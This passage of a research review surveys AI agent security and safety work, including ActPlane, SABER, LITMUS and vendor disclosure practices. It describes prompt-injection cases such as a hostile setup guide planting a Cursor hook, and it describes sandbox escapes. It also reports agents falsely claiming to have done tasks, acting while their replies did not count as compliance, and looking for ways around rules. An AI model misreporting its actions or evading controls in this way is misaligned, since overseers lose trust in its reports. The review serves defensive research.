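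The system also addresses incomplete policies by letting the agent write rules itself. The agent can read the project, find out which command runs the tests, and turn "run the tests before committing" into a precise kernel rule. It can add restrictions for itself but can't weaken rules that somebody loaded before it started. The agent's own rules protect against forgetfulness more than attack, since an agent under an attacker's control could decline to write any.

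In tests with 114 rule violations, ActPlane detected 77.2%, while three systems that checked tool calls detected 34–40%. Agents went on to follow the rule in 31.4% of the detected cases when the kernel gave only a generic refusal, and in 97.7% when ActPlane explained the rule and how to comply. Harnesses that return a bare error may therefore make the model more likely to look for a way around the rule.

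Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 safety tasks, mostly workplace and personal-assistant jobs. Without protection, 106 ended in an unsafe outcome, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%. It intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The test tasks asked for something harmful in the request itself, and a model wrote the rules from that request, so the results are weak evidence of how well ActPlane handles instructions hidden in a file. ActPlane slowed the machine by 1.9% to 8.4%.

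ActPlane handles an unrestricted shell better than the other systems do, but it still misses harm that depends on a file's contents, and its labels accumulate until they restrict harmless work. Its rules also apply only to the agent and its descendant processes, so they probably would not have covered Cursor's hook engine unless the user had started the whole editor under ActPlane.

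## Why the two fields have studied this so little together

CaMeL, Progent, CapScope and ActPlane, which all appeared in 2025 or 2026, apply ideas from computer security to language models. The claim that security and AI safety ignore each other, which researchers still often make, is now true only of some parts of the subject.

### How neglected the combination is

Christodorescu and colleagues write that most work on agent security takes the AI standpoint and lacks the perspective of systems security. Li and colleagues compared published defences with their list of operating-system mechanisms and found that most either isolate the whole agent or check skills and tool servers for malicious content. Few protect one part of an agent from another, for example with a log that the agent can't change.

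In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call security analysis of coding agents "underexplored". None of the earlier studies they list covers more than two agents. They examined eight by intercepting the messages between agent and model and reverse-engineering some of the products, and found 15 security issues. Without the user's approval, they could run any command in five of the agents and steal data from anywhere on the machine in four.

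All three papers aim to fill the gap they describe, so the researchers have a reason to make it look wide. Publication counts suggest otherwise. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to sort 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark.

| Benchmark papers | January–August 2024 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,683 | 5,734 |
| Testing agents | 152 (9.0%) | 1,624 (28.3%) |
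| About cybersecurity | 51 (3.0%) | 388 (6.8%) |
| Scoring by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring with a language model as judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |

Some of the cybersecurity papers probably test whether a model can attack or defend other people's software, so not all 388 are about agent safety. Wang confirmed by hand that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection, but did not check the categories the same way. Even so, sorting errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in papers that test agents.

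*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also shows growth. It covers 116 papers selected from 1,634 search results, including 31 from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. These counts slightly overstate the growth, because Chu required older preprints to have at least 20 citations but waived this for recent ones. Still, the survey includes seven peer-reviewed papers on external tool servers alone, at venues including DSN, a conference on dependable systems, and the AI conferences AAAI and ICLR.

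Chu's search also left out most company advisories and talks at hacker conferences. Several of the cases above came from security companies, including Adversa AI, Pillar Security and Accomplish AI, so academic counts understate how much practical work there is. British and American government institutes also helped develop the prompt-injection test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5.

None of these figures measures how often security and safety researchers work together. The closest evidence is about AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of those two fields. Safety and security may be less divided, since they share more methods. The paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, for instance, has authors from Google, Meta, the AI-testing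 firm Gray Swan and three universities.

Researchers have studied agent security, but they have done much less work that traces both the model's decision and its effect on the machine, particularly when nobody is attacking.

### An attacker, or a badly behaved model

Security researchers usually begin with an attacker and a program whose code they can examine. Li and colleagues point out that operating-system designers developed each protection against a specific threat and assumed that any running program might be hostile. The companies that built agents instead treated the model as cooperative.

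Christodorescu and colleagues explain why the older methods are hard to apply. A security proof starts from something the attacker can't break, which might be the difficulty of factoring a large number in cryptography or a kernel the attacker can't alter in an operating system. For an agent, it isn't clear what that starting point could be. They also leave open whether to treat a model as a program, which engineers can sometimes prove correct, or as a person who makes mistakes, whom they can only train and supervise.

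Safety researchers have mostly studied the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues complain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that prompt injection has dominated recent research, although it is only one of the problems agents create.

The deletion of the Davidovs' photographs fits neither approach. There was no attacker for a security researcher to model, and a safe model should not refuse a request to tidy a desktop.

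### What each study leaves out

The same division appears in the scope of the studies. Li and colleagues treat the model as the agent's processor and leave the study of its properties to other researchers.

Pirch and colleagues leave out coding agents because they consider their tools and permissions more tightly controlled than OpenClaw's. This reason looks weak, given that Lee and colleagues could run any command in five coding agents. The comparison with OpenClaw is fairer, since OpenClaw can install skills written by strangers and change its own code.

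NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance limits the damage that "inaccurate or adversarially manipulated output" from AI tools can do, but it sets aside the output itself as the user's responsibility. The user has to notice when an agent has misunderstood a request or inserted a fault into the code.

The safety benchmark *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite gap. It evaluates what agents do to a project but excludes attacks that compromise the host.

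Each of these limits is reasonable, but someone would have to combine all four approaches to study the whole incident in which a Cursor hook was planted through a hostile setup guide. Li and colleagues would not study why the model obeyed the guide, and Pirch and colleagues would exclude Cursor as a coding agent. NVIDIA's rules would block the write to the hook's settings, but they don't address why the agent attempted it. SABER could detect a harmful change to the project, but it has no editor on the host to run the hook.

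### Benchmarks that check what happened to the machine

Many benchmarks can't detect this kind of damage because they score what the model writes or whether it finishes the task. In Wang's collection, 44.0% of the 2026 papers on agents use a language model as a judge. Scoring by execution is becoming more common, but this category also includes running a model's code to see whether it works, which doesn't show what else the code changed.

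SABER has 716 tasks, each in a new Docker container with source code, settings and a Git history. They fall into three groups:

- In 289 tasks, the project or a tool's output contains hostile instructions.
- In 186 tasks, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe and a dangerous way to do the job. In one of them, it can relocate some data safely or use a clean-up method that may delete a shared cache.
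- In 241 tasks, a file or comment in the project warns that the obvious action would be unsafe, for instance because the database is in live use.

The benchmark records the agent's commands and the resulting changes. A run counts as harmful if it includes a command forbidden for that task or breaks a general rule, such as one against destructive changes to files. A language model then looks for harm that the rules missed. For a run $r$, the verdict is

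$$H(r) = H_{\text{rule}}(r) \lor H_{\text{LLM}}(r),$$

so the run is harmful if either check flags it. The judge can add violations but never remove one, so an overly broad rule would raise the harm rate without any correction.

Hu and colleagues also ran the same 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks. The table gives the rates of unsafe behaviour for three of the models on two of these benchmarks. AgentHarm gives models harmful requests, and InjecAgent hides instructions in the results of simulated tools.

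| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | SABER: hostile text | SABER: no attacker | SABER: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.4% | 6.5% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on both older tests and was the safest model on SABER, yet it did harm in 54.7% of SABER runs overall. It did harm more often without an attacker than with one. Its training against hostile text may have helped it resist attacks but done little to reduce ordinary carelessness. Across all models, the average harm rate was 70.1% with hostile text and 68.3% with no attacker. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 47.7% of harmful runs, nearly twice the share that came from obeying injected instructions.

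The 54.7% excludes runs in which the model refused without good reason or failed. Across all runs, Opus 4.6 did harm in about 47%, completed the task safely in 31%, and refused with good reason in about 8%. Hu and colleagues built every task around a danger, so even the lower figure is not an accident rate for normal work. They also ran the models in a simple harness of their own, so the results don't show what the approval prompts or sandbox in Claude Code or Codex would have stopped. Two other harnesses gave similar harm rates on a sample of 100 tasks.

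*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a full Ubuntu system. Its 819 cases consist of 117 dangerous requests, such as stopping a security service or sending a login token to a stranger, and six disguised versions of each. After each conversation, a program runs commands to inspect the machine. Two language models then judge the result separately, one mainly from the machine's state and the other only from the agent's reply. The benchmark then restores the machine so that damage from one case can't affect the next.

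On the undisguised requests, the agent carried out 40.6% of the dangerous operations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest rate of the six models, and 71.5% with DeepSeek-v3.2, the highest. In 4.6% to 6.0% of cases, depending on the model, the agent falsely claimed to have done something. In another 2.9% to 4.8%, it carried out the operation although its reply did not count as compliance.

This last group can include agents that agreed to the request without confirming completion, because the scoring rules don't count such replies as compliance. Zhang and colleagues' description of the group as agents that refuse in words while the operation has already finished is therefore too strong. In 351 cases that people checked, the judges were also wrong about the reply 4.0% of the time and about the machine 2.0% of the time. Either mistake can create a false mismatch, so the exact rate of hidden actions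 is uncertain. The mismatches are still a good reason to inspect the machine instead of relying on the agent's account.

*AgentS4D* (2026) separates safety from success in another way. It has 328 cases, run in 6,560 combinations of case and configuration. For each run, a fixed script checks the files, the agent's actions and their effects on the environment, and reports safety and task completion as separate results. An agent that completes the task but leaks a password passes on task completion and fails on safety.

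### Changing products and disposable machines

Results like these go out of date quickly. Hu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Products also change, as NemoClaw did after Pirch and colleagues tested it.

Responsible disclosure adds to the problem, because researchers give vendors time to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Lee and colleagues withheld the names and versions of their eight agents for this reason. Readers can learn which kinds of mistake are common, but can't check whether a product they use still has the flaws.

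Testing what an agent does to a machine also takes more equipment than collecting its answers, because the researcher needs a machine that the agent can safely damage and a way to restore it. Some SABER runs ended early because the agent had wrecked its own container. In the hand-checked LITMUS cases, the commands that restore the machine failed 2.8% of the time, so some damage may have carried over into later tests.

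Isolation also removes things that matter in real accidents. SABER uses imitation network services, and its containers lack cloud permissions, multiple users and programs that run for weeks. Cowork's shared disk and Docker's key proxy both failed where the isolated machine connected to something outside it, and a sealed container has no such connection. Better monitoring inside the container, such as the kernel-level recording that Pirch and colleagues used, would not fill that gap.

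These costs may explain why such tests came late, but they explain any neglect today less well. The share of benchmark papers that score by execution rose by more than half in two years, while the total number of papers more than tripled.

### When a flaw does not count as a vulnerability

A successful security report usually leads to a patch and often to a CVE number, the public identifier of a known flaw. If the attack depends on misleading the model, the vendor may instead decide that the attack falls outside the product's security boundary.

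OpenClaw's rules normally exclude reports that show only prompt injection, and Google gave a similar reason for downgrading the Antigravity flaws. OpenAI attributed the Docker escape to a user setting, and Anthropic attributed the SharedRoot escape to a fault in Linux, so neither company treated the escape as a vulnerability in its own product.

Vendors have some good reasons for these rules. A patch should remove a vulnerability from the new version, but nobody can release a model that is certain never to obey hostile text. Such reports can also be hard to reproduce, as Bugcrowd found when the model refused the instruction in the `git show` report. Lee and colleagues concede that someone who controls a whole project is already a strong attacker, since the project's own code can do harm.

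Pirch and colleagues would reject most of these reasons, because under their threat model an attack that depends on misleading the model still exposes a flaw in the product. Lee and colleagues also found that seven of the eight agents they studied load instruction files from a project without telling the user, so hostile text can reach the model before the programmer has decided to run anything.

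Vendors accept many other reports about agents. Cursor's hook flaw received a CVE number and a fix, and by May 2026 OpenClaw had more than 100 CVEs, five of them critical. The rules mainly exclude attacks in which the software worked as its developers intended and the model made the bad decision, and these are the attacks where security and safety research overlap most.

A report that a vendor closes as informational may never appear in public vulnerability databases, which some researchers use to build benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took 44 of their 117 basic requests from such databases, and Hu and colleagues used records from them as one source of tasks. Benchmarks built this way will probably contain too few of the flaws that vendors class as informational.

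Vendors could avoid the problem of reproduction by using scripted tool calls, as Li and colleagues did. Such calls would have exposed the `git show` flaw regardless of the model's output. The method works only if the vendor has stated what the agent must be unable to do. With OpenClaw's default settings, for example, a script could delete the owner's files without crossing any boundary the project claims to enforce.
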